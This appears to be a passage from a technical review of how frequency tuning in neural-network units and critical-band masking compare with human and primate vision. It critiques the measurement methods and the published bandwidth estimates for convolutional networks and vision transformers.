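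Lima and colleagues average responses over phase, although their units can have negative outputs. Their curves therefore reflect only the part of each response that does not reverse sign with phase. A sharply tuned unit that is very sensitive to phase could look untuned, or its measured preferred frequency could reflect only a small nonlinear part of its response.

### The bandwidth of a Gabor filter

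A Gabor filter is a grating under a Gaussian window. It is a useful test case because its bandwidth follows from its shape, so an experimenter can check the whole procedure against a known answer. Across its stripes, the filter's weights are

$$g(x)=e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\cos(2\pi f_0x)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the window and $f_0$ the frequency of the stripes. The gain of this filter is a Gaussian centred on $f_0$, proportional to $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2(f-f_0)^2}$. It falls to half its peak at

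$$f=f_0\pm\frac{k}{\pi\sigma},\qquad k=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2}}\approx 0.589$$

Let $s=\sigma f_0$, the ratio of the window's standard deviation to the wavelength of the stripes. Dividing the upper half-height frequency by the lower one and taking the logarithm gives the bandwidth in octaves:

$$B=\log_2\frac{\pi s+k}{\pi s-k}$$

If the stripes have a wavelength of 8 pixels, which is 28 cycles across a 224-pixel image, and the window has a standard deviation of 4.48 pixels, then $s$ is 0.56 and the gain is half its maximum at 18.6 and 37.4 cycles per image. The second frequency is almost exactly twice the first, so the bandwidth is one octave.

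Keeping the window and changing the stripes gives different bandwidths:

| Wavelength (pixels) | Cycles per image | $s$ | Bandwidth (octaves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18.7 | 0.37 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 56 | 1.12 | 0.5 |

All kernels in an ordinary convolutional layer have the same size, so if their windows fill the kernel, the coarse filters will be broader in octaves than the fine ones, whatever the network has learned. The formula leaves out a mirror-image component at $-f_0$, which matters only if the window's standard deviation is below about a third of a wavelength. At $s=0.187$ or less, the formula has no finite value because the Gaussian does not fall to half its height before reaching zero frequency.

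### What should count as a tuned unit

A unit's preferred frequency, the one at which it responds most, is not enough to show tuning, because any unit whose response varies with frequency has one. A tuned unit should have a band-pass curve, one that falls to half its peak height on both sides of the peak within the tested range. If the response is still rising at the highest frequency tested, the unit may be high-pass, and its measured preferred frequency depends more on where the tested range ends than on the unit itself.

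The fitted function should also match the curve well, but a flexible function can meet this requirement easily. Lima and colleagues fit a function with seven parameters to eight frequencies, and accept fits with an $R^2$ (the share of variation the fit explains) of at least 0.10. They describe such thresholds as loose criteria for descriptive summaries. Their frequencies are about 0.7 octaves apart, so a curve one octave wide has only one or two samples above half height. That's enough to locate a peak roughly, but bandwidths estimated from such a fit are unreliable.

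The preferred frequency should also stay the same when contrast changes, but the bandwidth can change even if the underlying filter is linear. Convolutional layers usually add a constant, the bias, before the rectifier, and a negative bias acts as a threshold. Suppose the one-octave Gabor filter above has a peak response of 1 at full contrast, and the unit outputs only the amount by which the filter's response exceeds 0.5. At full contrast the output peaks at 0.5 and falls to half of that where the filter's response is 0.75, so the measured bandwidth is 0.63 octaves. At a contrast of 0.6 the bandwidth shrinks to 0.34 octaves, and at 0.5 the unit does not respond. Lima and colleagues measured responses at eight contrasts, but only at each unit's preferred frequency and orientation, so their measurements show how the response grows with contrast but not whether the tuning curve keeps its shape.

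A last comparison is with an untrained network, because random weights also produce frequency preferences. A kernel with two random weights is always low-pass if they have the same sign and high-pass if they have opposite signs, and larger random kernels can be band-pass by chance. Shuffling the frequency labels, a common statistical control, does not rule out this explanation. A small kernel has a smooth frequency response whatever its weights are, so many untrained units would look more tuned than their own shuffled curves. The evidence that learning created the tuning is the difference between the distributions of tuning in the trained and untrained networks.

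### Surveys of convolutional networks

Tariq, Tursun and colleagues (2018), in *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?*, presented gratings to several convolutional networks trained to classify images, including VGG-16, AlexNet, ShuffleNet and SqueezeNet. To remove the effect of orientation, they used patterns of concentric rings, which contain every orientation, and they averaged each feature map over the image. In the fourth convolutional layer of VGG-16, for example, the responses of some feature maps changed much more steeply with frequency than those of others.

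They summarised each feature map $m$ in layer $k$ with a score:

$$\mu_1(k,m)=\sum_f \mathrm{CSF}(f)\left|\frac{\partial a_m^k(I_f)}{\partial f}\right|$$

In this formula, $a_m^k(I_f)$ is the average response to a grating of frequency $f$, and CSF is the human contrast sensitivity function. The score measures how much the response changes with frequency, with most weight on the frequencies that people see best. Without the weights, a response that rises from 0 to 1 and stays there scores 1, one that rises to 1 and falls back to 0 scores 2, and one that does this twice scores 4. High scores therefore show that feature maps are sensitive to frequency, but not how many are band-pass or how wide their bands are.

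Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, directly measured preferred frequency and bandwidth in each layer of eight convolutional networks. They trained three versions of each architecture on ImageNet. The standard version used only sharp images. In the weak-blur version, 69 per cent of the images were sharp and most of the others only slightly blurred, to imitate the blur people encounter as they look around. The strong-blur version used five levels of blur equally often, up to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 8 pixels, which removes more than half the amplitude above 6 cycles per image.

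The standard networks preferred the highest frequencies, the weak-blur networks intermediate ones and the strong-blur networks the lowest. The architectures were the same in all three conditions, so the shift must come from the training images. Blur training also broadened the tuning of units in most of the networks, particularly in the middle layers, probably because many units learned to respond to the same feature whether it was sharp or blurred. If the networks had only added narrow low-frequency units to the ones they already had, the average preferred frequency would have dropped without the average unit's tuning becoming broader.

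Jang and Tong interpret the result as support for the view that standard networks rely on high frequencies when they classify images. Tuning alone cannot establish that. An average preferred frequency also doesn't show how many units are band-pass, because a layer full of high-pass units would have a high average as well.

Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, compared ordinary convolutional networks with networks trained to resist small changes to the image designed to mislead them. The more robust networks had preferred frequencies closer to those of neurons in macaque V1. Together with the blur experiments, this suggests that standard networks prefer high frequencies because of ordinary training on sharp photographs, rather than because convolution requires it.

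### Comparing units with neurons

Comparing preferred frequencies with those in V1 requires an assumption about how many degrees of visual angle the network's image spans, because physiologists measure preferred frequency in cycles per degree. This choice scales every preferred frequency in the network by the same factor. Bandwidths in octaves do not depend on it, so they allow a stricter comparison.

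The comparison should also cover whole distributions, because a layer could have the same median preferred frequency as V1 but lack units at either end of the range. With a suitable choice of layer and field of view, units in some ImageNet-trained convolutional networks come close to the macaque distributions for frequency tuning. The same layer tends to match V1 less closely on other properties, such as how stimuli outside a neuron's receptive field suppress its response. A classical model of V1, built from Gabor filters with a rectifying stage and divisive normalisation, matches the full set of properties better.

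The biological reference values are uncertain. Broderick, Simoncelli and Winawer (2021), in *Mapping Spatial Frequency Preferences Across Human Primary Visual Cortex*, note that the tuning of V1 neurons depends on their position in the visual field and that published estimates for human V1 disagree. A convolutional layer applies the same kernels everywhere, so it can match V1 at one distance from the centre of gaze but not at another.

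Lima and colleagues trained eight convolutional architectures, such as AlexNet and ResNet-18, to predict neural activity from videos recorded as mice moved freely. They then measured how the 108 outputs of each network's visual stage responded to gratings at 16 orientations, 16 phases and eight frequencies between 0.01 and 0.32 cycles per pixel. The average preferred frequency was 0.126 cycles per pixel, with a spread of 0.050. On their scale, the average is 0.084 cycles per degree, which they describe as broadly compatible with mouse V1.

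This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test could hardly have produced a very different result. The images were only 60 × 80 pixels and represented 90 × 120 degrees, so every preferred frequency had to lie between about 0.007 and 0.21 cycles per degree. If preferred frequencies were spread evenly in octaves over that range, their average would be about 0.09 cycles per pixel, which is not far from 0.126. Testing untrained networks with the same gratings would show how much of the match comes from learning. Gratings at the bottom of the range also complete less than one cycle across the image, so their average brightness changes with phase. A unit that responds only to brightness can therefore appear to prefer a low frequency.

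### Vision transformers

Researchers have learned more from gratings about orientation than about frequency in transformers. In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (August 2026) surveyed vision transformers trained by several methods, including classification, matching images with captions, and filling in missing patches. They used gratings with 36 orientations, four phases and five spatial frequencies, each at a contrast of 1 and with a Gaussian window. For each unit, they kept the frequency at which its orientation tuning was sharpest. They did this only to give each unit a fair chance of showing orientation tuning, and they left measuring frequency tuning to future work.

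The survey is still a useful model for that work, especially in its controls. Choosing the best of five frequencies inflates a unit's orientation score, because any of the five scores can be high by chance. Mohan and colleagues therefore shuffled the orientation labels at all five frequencies, kept the highest shuffled score, and repeated this many times. They counted a unit as selective only if fewer than 5 per cent of these shuffled scores matched or exceeded its real score. A frequency survey that picks the best orientation for each unit needs the same correction.

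They also followed one transformer, OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, through training and compared it with a version that had random weights. Training increased the number of orientation-selective units in the early and middle layers, while selectivity in the deep layers declined. Without the random-weight comparison, an experimenter could easily have mistaken selectivity that was present from the start for an effect of training.

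The narrow range of tested frequencies is the main obstacle to extending the results. Mohan and colleagues set the upper limit at $0.75P/2$ cycles per image, where $P$ is the patch width in pixels, to stay below the highest frequency that the patch grid can represent. For 16-pixel patches, the limit is 6 cycles per image. In a 224-pixel image, this limit excludes more than four octaves below the pixel Nyquist limit, including all gratings that fit a whole cycle into a patch. The limit given by the printed formula also rises with patch size, although larger patches make a coarser grid. For 32-pixel patches, the formula allows 12 cycles per image, but the resulting 7 × 7 grid can represent only 3.5.

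A frequency survey can include frequencies above the limit of the patch grid, because tokens can carry detail finer than the spacing between patches. The experimenter needs to test several phases and record individual tokens as well as their average. Averaging over tokens first can hide the unit's tuning, because a grating usually has a different phase in each patch, so positive and negative responses cancel.

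Transformers also make it unclear what counts as a unit. Each attention or MLP layer adds its output to a running list of numbers for every token, called the residual stream. An engineer could mix the numbers in this list and adjust the surrounding weights to undo the mixing, without changing what the network computes. If one number responds only to gratings of 14 cycles per image and another only to 56, replacing them with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$, turns two sharply tuned units into two that each have peaks at both 14 and 56.

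For this reason, Mohan and colleagues measured three kinds of unit: the raw numbers in the residual stream, neurons inside the MLP layers, and features from sparse autoencoders. In the MLP layers, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which rules out arbitrary mixing. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features out of a larger learned set. Each autoencoder had 2,048 features and was trained on the layer's responses to 256 photographs, rotated at random so that the features would not reflect the photographs' surplus of horizontal and vertical edges. The features are easier to interpret than raw numbers, but their frequency tuning depends on both the network and the autoencoder.

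### Whether tuned units form groups

A frequency channel may be a group of units, so it matters whether similarly tuned units are also grouped together in the network. In a standard convolutional layer, a unit's position among the feature maps has little meaning, because their order is arbitrary and the next layer can combine any of them. Some architectures have separate branches, each with its own feature maps, which makes it possible to check whether similarly tuned units fall in the same branch.

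AlexNet is the best-known case. Its designers split the first two layers into two branches to train the network on two GPUs, and the branches cannot exchange information until after the second layer. *Branch Specialization*, an article in *Distill*, reports that the first-layer filters separated by branch during training, with black-and-white Gabor filters forming on one branch and low-frequency colour detectors on the other.

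This is good evidence that a branched network can separate types of filter without being told to. It is less convincing as evidence for frequency channels, because the two groups differ in colour as well as in frequency. The split may be based on colour, with the difference in frequency as a side effect. A network trained on greyscale images could help to decide between the two explanations. If its branches still split into coarse and fine filters, colour cannot be the reason. Even then, a branch with Gabor filters of several frequencies would be a collection of channels rather than a single channel.

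Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, looked for the same effect deeper in a network, using sparse autoencoders to extract features from five consecutive blocks late in InceptionV1. Each block processes its input in parallel branches with kernels of different sizes. Bozoukov found examples of specialisation in every block, in the branch with 5 × 5 kernels and in one with 1 × 1 kernels, and similar features seemed to gather in the same branch from block to block.

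Kernel size does not explain such grouping in the 1 × 1 branch. A larger kernel can be more selective for frequency, but a 1 × 1 kernel has no spatial extent and passes every frequency on its grid equally, so any frequency preference there comes from the feature maps it combines. Neither the AlexNet observation nor the InceptionV1 examples are based on tuning curves. Measuring every unit with gratings could test whether units in one branch are more alike in preferred frequency than units in different branches, and whether the similarity remains after matching the units for colour and orientation.

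Researchers can also group units by what they respond to, regardless of their location in the network. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1*, another *Distill* article, sorts the network's early units into families such as colour detectors and "complex Gabor" detectors, which, like complex cells in visual cortex, respond to a grating at any phase. These families describe similarities that people recognise in the units, and do not imply that the network processes the members of a family as a group.

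### Multiple peaks and natural images

A fitted curve with one preferred frequency can misdescribe a unit that has several. Extra peaks can come from mixed units, like those in the residual stream, and from subsampling. If a layer keeps every fourth pixel of a 224-pixel image without blurring it first, gratings of 42, 70 and 98 cycles per image produce the same samples as one of 14 cycles, apart from phase. A unit tuned to 14 cycles after the subsampling then has peaks at all four frequencies. Filters in earlier layers may weaken the extra peaks without removing them. Rectifiers also add peaks, because a rectified grating contains a component at twice its frequency. A later filter tuned to 56 cycles can therefore respond to a grating of 28.

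If a unit has equal peaks at 14 and 56 cycles, fitting a single broad Gaussian may put its preferred frequency at 28, where the unit hardly responds. A difference of Gaussians may reproduce both peaks, but the reported preferred frequency is still that of the taller peak, and a small change in contrast can shift it by two octaves. Sampling finely enough to see separate peaks and reporting all of them avoids these problems. A unit with two distant peaks is selective for frequency, but it is not a frequency channel in the sense of responding to one band.

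A tuning curve's value also depends on whether it predicts the unit's response to ordinary images. If the unit is a linear filter followed by a rectifier, the amplitude and phase of its response to every grating determine the filter's weights, and the weights and bias determine its response to any photograph. The usual tuning curve combines the phases, which discards information about which bar positions the unit responds to. In a deeper layer, the response to a photograph can also depend on combinations of frequencies, which no single grating contains.

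The evidence on this point is indirect. Tariq and colleagues combined their frequency score with a similar score for orientation and used the result to rank feature maps. The highest-ranked maps predicted people's ratings of distorted photographs better than the lowest-ranked ones, so responses to gratings carry some information about how useful a feature map is for photographs. The result doesn't show that a unit's preferred frequency predicts its response to a particular photograph. Testing that would require predicting each unit's response to new photographs from its responses to gratings, then comparing the prediction with the recorded response.

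Some units would probably do badly on such a test. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes units that respond to boundaries between fine and coarse texture. A grating that fills the whole image contains no such boundary.

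## Adding noise band by band to find a network's recognition channel

Researchers use gratings to measure the tuning of single units, and critical-band masking to find a whole network's recognition channel, which is the frequency band where added noise most harms recognition. Masking needs only the observer's answers, so people and networks can take the same test.

### From tones to letters

Harvey Fletcher developed the method to study hearing, in *Auditory patterns* (1940). Noise close to a tone's frequency makes the tone harder for a listener to detect, while noise far from it has little effect. The range of frequencies where noise interferes, called the critical band, is used to estimate the width of the filter that picks up the tone.

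Solomon and Pelli (1994), in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, asked whether the filters that detect gratings are also used in everyday tasks such as reading. They measured the contrast energy people need to identify a letter in noise. Suppose the noise covers all frequencies below a cut-off, and the energy needed rises only as the cut-off goes from 2 to 4 cycles per letter, staying constant below and above that range. Then only noise between 2 and 4 cycles per letter interferes with identification, so the channel spans that range.

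The usual model behind this reasoning is a linear filter followed by a decision:

$$E=E_0+c\sum_b N_bG_b$$

Here $E$ is the energy the letter needs, $E_0$ the energy it needs without noise, $N_b$ the noise power in band $b$, $G_b$ the filter's power gain in that band and $c$ a constant. Adding noise to one band at a time measures each $G_b$, provided the effects of different bands add up. Solomon and Pelli checked this by combining two noises with no frequencies in common. According to Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026), in *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, their effects on the energy threshold nearly added up. This supports the model, but it does not show that people process the different bands of the letter independently, since a single broad filter would also add up the power of two separate noises.

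Observers could also avoid the noise by using other frequencies. A person with several filters might identify a letter from higher frequencies when the noise is low-frequency, and the experiment would then find a different channel from the one that person normally uses. Low-pass and high-pass noise would therefore reveal different channels. However, *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier letter experiments found the same channel with both.

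The width of the letter channel is less settled. *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision* (Chung, Legge and Tjan, 2002) puts Solomon and Pelli's value at about two octaves. The 2023 paper describes the channel as one octave wide, but also quotes a later measurement of 1.6 ± 0.7 octaves.

Researchers have often identified this channel with the filters that detect gratings, and *Grouping in object recognition* does so explicitly. Chung and colleagues instead asked whether letter identification requires narrow channels. Multiplying two broad curves can produce a narrow peak, for example if the useful information in letters falls with frequency while the observer's sensitivity rises over the same range.

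The recognition channel depends on the stimulus as well as the observer. According to *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification*, people use higher frequencies, in cycles per letter, when the letters are larger. Filtering the letters also changes the channel. In *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions*, Young and Smithson (2014) found that they could not predict the shift caused by optical defects from the change in the letters' spectrum.

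### Fourteen people and 76 networks

Subramanian and colleagues applied the method to networks in 2023. They took 1,100 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle, clock and knife, cropped them to 224 × 224 pixels, converted them to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 20 per cent of the original. The low contrast let them add strong noise without pushing many pixels past black or white. Clipping those pixels would have distorted the noise and spread some of its power into other bands.

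The noise came in seven bands, each an octave wide, with nominal centres at 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. Its standard deviation was 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. At a given level, every band had the same noise power. Photographs also have roughly equal power in every octave, so the signal-to-noise ratio was similar across bands.

Fourteen people did the task online, looking at each image for as long as they liked and then clicking one of 16 category buttons. The networks classified the same images. They produce probabilities for ImageNet's 1,000 fine categories, so Subramanian and colleagues averaged the probabilities within each of the 16 broad categories and took the category with the highest average as the answer. Twelve of the 88 available networks recognised fewer than half of the grey, low-contrast images even without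 noise. The remaining 76 included convolutional networks, vision transformers and adversarially trained networks, which learn from images with small perturbations designed to cause errors.

For each band, the next step was to find the weakest noise that brought accuracy down to 50 per cent. A band scored 4 if noise of 0.02 was enough, 3 for 0.04, 2 for 0.08 and 1 for 0.16. It scored 0 if accuracy stayed above 50 per cent even at 0.16. Subramanian and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to the seven scores:

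$$f(x)=A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The variable $x$ is the band's number, so one unit of $x$ is one octave. The three parameters give the three properties of the channel:

$$\text{bandwidth}=2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4}\qquad \text{centre frequency}=1.75\times2^{\mu}\qquad \text{peak noise sensitivity}=2^{A-4}$$

The bandwidth is the full width at half height, as for a unit's tuning curve, so a $\sigma$ of one octave gives a bandwidth of about 2.35 octaves.

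The recognition channel was 1.00 octave wide in people. In the networks, its width ranged from 2.30 octaves for the transformer ViT-B to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that people use the same one-octave channel for objects, letters and gratings, and that the network channel is two to four times as wide.

The published figures for the network range are not fully consistent. In the supplementary material to *Spatial frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, ViT-B has a $\sigma$ of 1.49, which gives a bandwidth of 3.5 octaves, and the narrowest network is EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network, at 2.3 octaves. The supplement also lists the adversarially trained network with the 5.98-octave channel among those that failed the 50 per cent criterion. The lower end of the range is about the same in both versions, but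 the upper end is uncertain.

### Whether the test can resolve one octave

A Gaussian with a bandwidth of one octave falls to half its peak half an octave away, and to $(1/2)^4$, or 1/16, one octave away. The noise bands are also an octave wide and an octave apart, so a channel this narrow will show up in only one band, or in two if it peaks between them. The human channel peaked between two bands, with fitted values of $A=4.00$, $\mu=4.50$ and $\sigma=0.42$. The table gives the height of that curve at each band, next to the curve for an ordinary ResNet-50.

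| Nominal centre of noise band (cycles per image) | People | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| 14 | 0.0 | 2.4 |
| 28 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 56 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 112 | 0.0 | 2.4 |

If the human scores were 2 in two bands and 0 in the other five, as the curve implies, they cannot determine both the height and the width of a Gaussian. One with a height of 3 and a bandwidth of 1.3 octaves also passes through both 2s and misses the zeros by less than 0.1. A height of 8 and a bandwidth of 0.7 octaves would fit as well. Reporting the bandwidth as 1.00 octave therefore greatly overstates its precision. When Subramanian and colleagues fitted each person separately, the average was 1.43 octaves, with a spread of 0.54.

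The network scores are coarse too, because each can take only five values. Several networks ended up with the same set of scores, and ResNet-50, ResNet-101, DarkNet-53 and three others have identical fits to two decimals. There were about 31 images for each combination of band and noise level, so an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of 9 percentage points, enough to move some scores by a full step.

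The scale of the scores also makes an observer who is more sensitive to noise in general seem to have a wider channel. Each step is a doubling of the noise, so half the peak score does not mean half the peak sensitivity. Suppose one observer scores 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 in five neighbouring bands, and a second tolerates only half as much noise in every band. The second observer's scores are each one step higher, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, although the two observers have the same relative sensitivity to the bands. The first observer's scores fall to half their peak one octave from the centre, and the second's one and a half octaves from it, so the measured bandwidths are two and three octaves.

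This matters for the comparison because ResNet-50 tolerated less noise than people even in the two bands where people were most sensitive. That lower tolerance doesn't explain the whole difference in channel width. The fitted curves are 1.4 steps apart in those two bands and 2.4 steps apart at 14 and 112 cycles, where the true gap may be larger because people's thresholds were above the strongest noise. Noise on either side of the human band therefore does extra harm to the network. The network's channel is broader, but the estimate that it is two to four times as broad depends on the scoring.

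Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues later fitted the same 14 people's answers with a different model. They defined the bandwidth as the range over which the noise power needed to halve accuracy is no more than twice its minimum. Because this cutoff is relative to the minimum, greater overall sensitivity to noise does not widen the band. By this definition, the human bandwidth was 1.5 octaves. A doubling of noise power is half a step on the 2023 scale, and at that level the 2023 curves are only 0.43 octaves wide for humans and 1.9 octaves wide for ResNet-50.

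The 2026 paper nevertheless compares its new human value with the old network value of around four octaves. The two values use different definitions of bandwidth. A fair comparison would also refit the network bandwidths, which might change as the human one did.

The channel's position is also uncertain. The refit put its centre near 19 cycles per image, compared with 39.6 in the original fit. Numbering the bands from 1 would produce almost exactly this twofold difference, because the formula $1.75\times2^\mu$ assumes that numbering starts at 0. The new model alone could also have moved the centre. The nominal band centres are themselves only approximate, because half of an octave band centred on 112 cycles per image would lie above the Nyquist limit of a 224-pixel image.

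### Shape bias and adversarial robustness

Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether the channel predicts other differences between people and networks, such as shape bias, which is measured with images whose shape and texture conflict, like a cat with an elephant's skin. People choose the shape 99 per cent of the time, while most networks did so for 10 to 20 per cent of the images. Networks with narrower channels had a stronger shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29 per cent of the variance in shape bias between networks, and the three channel properties together explained 51 per cent.

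The second was adversarial robustness, or accuracy on images altered to mislead the network. The three properties explained 66 per cent of the variance among the adversarially trained networks, but this group was a single series of at most ten ResNet-50s, and the supplement excludes three of them. On average, three random predictors would explain a third of the variance among ten networks and half among seven. When Subramanian and colleagues repeated the analysis with a weaker attack, the correlation between bandwidth and robustness in this group was no longer significant.

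The direction of the correlation also varied, with wider channels going with more robustness among adversarially trained networks but less among the others. Subramanian and colleagues still suggested that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) examines this link in networks guided by neural data.

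Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) found weaker relationships in an independent check, *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* They measured 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training, so architecture cannot explain any correlation. They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in every noise condition and scored the answers against all 1,000 categories. They also set each network's threshold relative to its own accuracy on low-contrast images without noise.

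The relative threshold was necessary. With 1,000 categories and a fixed threshold of 50 per cent, an ordinary ResNet-50 counts as failing in every band, so the scores are nearly flat and the Gaussian fit gives a bandwidth of 11,295 octaves. With the relative threshold, the same network has a bandwidth of 5.7 octaves, compared with 4.0 for the ResNet-50 in the 2023 study. Scoring was still coarse despite the larger image set, because there were still only five noise levels. At least 12 of the 48 networks have the same bandwidth of 4.74 octaves and the same centre of 38.85 cycles per image.

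In this collection, the centre frequency did not correlate with any measure of generalisation. Networks with wider channels tended to be more adversarially robust but less accurate on ordinary and corrupted photographs. When Gavrikov and Keuper used the original test on their networks, they found no reasonable correlation except among the adversarially trained ones.

Their measurements also count against a general link between narrow channels and shape bias. As adversarial training increased in one series, shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.69 while bandwidth rose from 5.7 to 7.9 octaves. In the 2023 correlation, wider bandwidth went with lower shape bias. Both studies found that strong adversarial training widens the measured channel, and this finding is better supported than the correlations across networks.

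### How much of the useful information networks use

A network's broad channel may be a weakness, or it may be a sensible use of the image if people are ignoring frequencies that would help them. Peiris, Patel and Murray (2026) tested this in *Characterizing critical bands and absolute efficiency of neural networks using ideal observers* by comparing 18 networks with five ideal observers, which are calculations that make the best possible use of the available information. The networks and ideal observers all classified ImageNet validation images, 50 from each of 1,000 categories, in filtered noise.

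The networks' critical bands averaged about two octaves. Peiris and colleagues describe this as consistent with the earlier work, although it is below the range published in 2023. A different definition of bandwidth could explain the difference, since ResNet-50's earlier curve is also about two octaves wide when measured where the noise power doubles.

The ideal observers had no band-pass channel. Low-frequency noise impaired them most, and their sensitivity fell in proportion to $1/f$. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so an observer that uses all the available information will rely heavily on those frequencies. Despite their broader channels, the networks therefore leave much of the useful low-frequency information unused, and people appear to use even less of it.

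Peiris and colleagues also measured the networks' efficiency in white noise, which contains all frequencies equally. Efficiency is the signal energy that an ideal observer needs, divided by the energy that the network needs. It was about $7\times10^{-5}$, so the networks needed about 14,000 times as much energy as the ideal observer, or 120 times as much contrast. Part of this difference may arise because an ideal observer that has every test image in advance can compare the noisy picture with each of them, whereas a network has to recognise photographs it was not trained on.

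### Backgrounds and brain areas

In *Influence of background on the spatial-frequency channel for object recognition*, Subramanian, Majaj and Pelli (2024) removed the backgrounds from photographs and repeated the 16-category test. The median bandwidth of the human recognition channel rose from 1 to roughly 1.5 octaves, whereas a fixed filter would have kept the same width. They had predicted an increase because people might use frequency to separate an object from its background, and so avoid frequencies that the two share.

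The increase is about as large as the difference between the two ways of averaging across people in the 2023 study, so its exact size means little. But if the increase is real, a one-octave channel results partly from cluttered photographs, and some of the difference between people and networks may come from how they handle backgrounds.

In a 2026 preprint, Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues looked for the channel in the brain. Ten people in a scanner viewed ten photographs, one from each of ten categories, with the same noise bands and levels as before, and also viewed the noise alone. Throughout, they did an unrelated task at the centre of the screen. The scanner recorded blood-oxygen signals along the ventral stream, the series of visual areas from V1 to the ventral temporal cortex that supports object recognition.

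The response to noise alone covered about two octaves in V1 and about five in the ventral temporal cortex. To find a recognition band, the researchers correlated the activity pattern on each trial with the average pattern for each noise-free photograph, and chose the photograph with the highest correlation. Noise disrupted this decoding over a band of about two octaves in every area, close to the 1.5 octaves for behaviour. The decoder had only one photograph per category, so it could identify pictures without generalising to new objects.

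Part of the difference could come from the measures, since the response band is the width of a fitted tuning curve at half height and the recognition band depends on noise power. But both are about two octaves in V1, so the definitions are unlikely to explain all of the separation in later areas. An area may respond to noise while the decoder can still identify the photograph, because the decoder relies on the correlation between activity patterns. That correlation doesn't change if noise raises the activity by the same amount at every point, so only noise that alters the pattern can make the decoder choose the wrong photograph.

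In an earlier study, *Revealing spatial-frequency channels in an ensemble encoding model of human fMRI*, Ozcelik, Subramanian and colleagues found a channel one octave wide in every visual area of a computer model that predicts brain activity from images. The bands later measured in real brains were about twice as wide, but they were also similar across areas.

### Recognition channels without tuned units

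The brain data show a broad response and a narrow recognition band in the same area. The two can come apart in a network as well, because the decision combines many units. In the simplest case, the network adds up the outputs of linear units with gains $H_i(f)$ and weights $w_i$, and the power gain of the whole is

$$G(f)=\left|\sum_i w_iH_i(f)\right|^2$$

Masking measures $G$, and many different sets of units can produce the same $G$.

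Two broadly tuned units can produce a narrow recognition channel. Suppose one unit passes everything below 56 cycles per image, the other passes everything below 28, and the decision depends on the first unit's response minus the second's. Noise at 14 cycles per image affects both units equally and cancels, while noise at 40 affects only the first and disturbs the decision. The recognition channel therefore runs from 28 to 56 cycles per image, or one octave, although neither unit has a band-pass tuning curve.

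Narrowly tuned units can also produce a broad channel. If five units are each an octave wide, are spaced an octave apart and all contribute to the decision, noise in any of their bands impairs recognition, and the recognition channel is about five octaves wide. A single unit five octaves wide would give the same result, so a network's broad channel is not evidence that its units are not narrowly tuned.

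For example, VOneResNet-50, one of the 76 networks, begins with a bank of Gabor filters whose tuning imitates that of V1 neurons, so it has frequency-tuned units by design. Its recognition channel is 4.2 octaves wide, compared with 4.0 for the ordinary ResNet-50. The 4.2 is calculated from the $\sigma$ of 1.79 in the supplement to *Spatial frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*.

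Noise can impair recognition even when it is added to a band that carries no useful information for the network. Vision transformers, for example, rescale each token by the spread of its values. Fine noise that increases this spread shrinks the part of the token that represents coarse shape, so the network may misidentify an object that it could recognise from coarse shape alone. Removing the fine frequencies from the photograph, however, would do no harm. Subramanian and colleagues noted in 2023 that filtering an image and masking it with noise also give different results in people.

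## Removing frequencies and reading gradients to find what a network relies on

Frequency reliance is how much a network's output depends on each frequency band of its input. Besides masking, researchers commonly measure it by removing a band from the image, adding single frequencies to the image, taking the Fourier transform of the network's gradient, or examining the frequencies in small image changes optimised to cause an error. These measures can rank the same bands differently, even for one network.

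### Removing or adding frequencies

To measure reliance by removal, an experimenter filters one frequency band out of an image and gives the result to the network. The experimenter then measures how much accuracy, or the score of the correct category, drops compared with the intact image. Repeating this for every band gives a reliance profile.

Removing frequencies can sharply reduce a network's accuracy even when the remaining frequencies contain enough information to classify most pictures. Krishnamachari and colleagues tested networks on CIFAR10 pictures, which are 32 pixels wide. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 94.9 per cent of the intact pictures correctly, but only 18.6 per cent when the pictures contained nothing above 5 cycles per image (guessing would give 10 per cent). Another ResNet-50, trained to be sensitive mainly to low frequencies, classified 78.3 per cent of the same filtered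 pictures correctly. The ordinary network did poorly because it had not learned to identify pictures from their coarse structure alone.

Training and testing networks on filtered images shows how much information a frequency band contains, but a network trained on intact photographs may not use that information. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) did this with severely filtered ImageNet photographs. Accuracy exceeded 30 per cent on low-pass images that looked like blobs of colour, and reached 50 per cent on high-pass images whose content was almost invisible to people.

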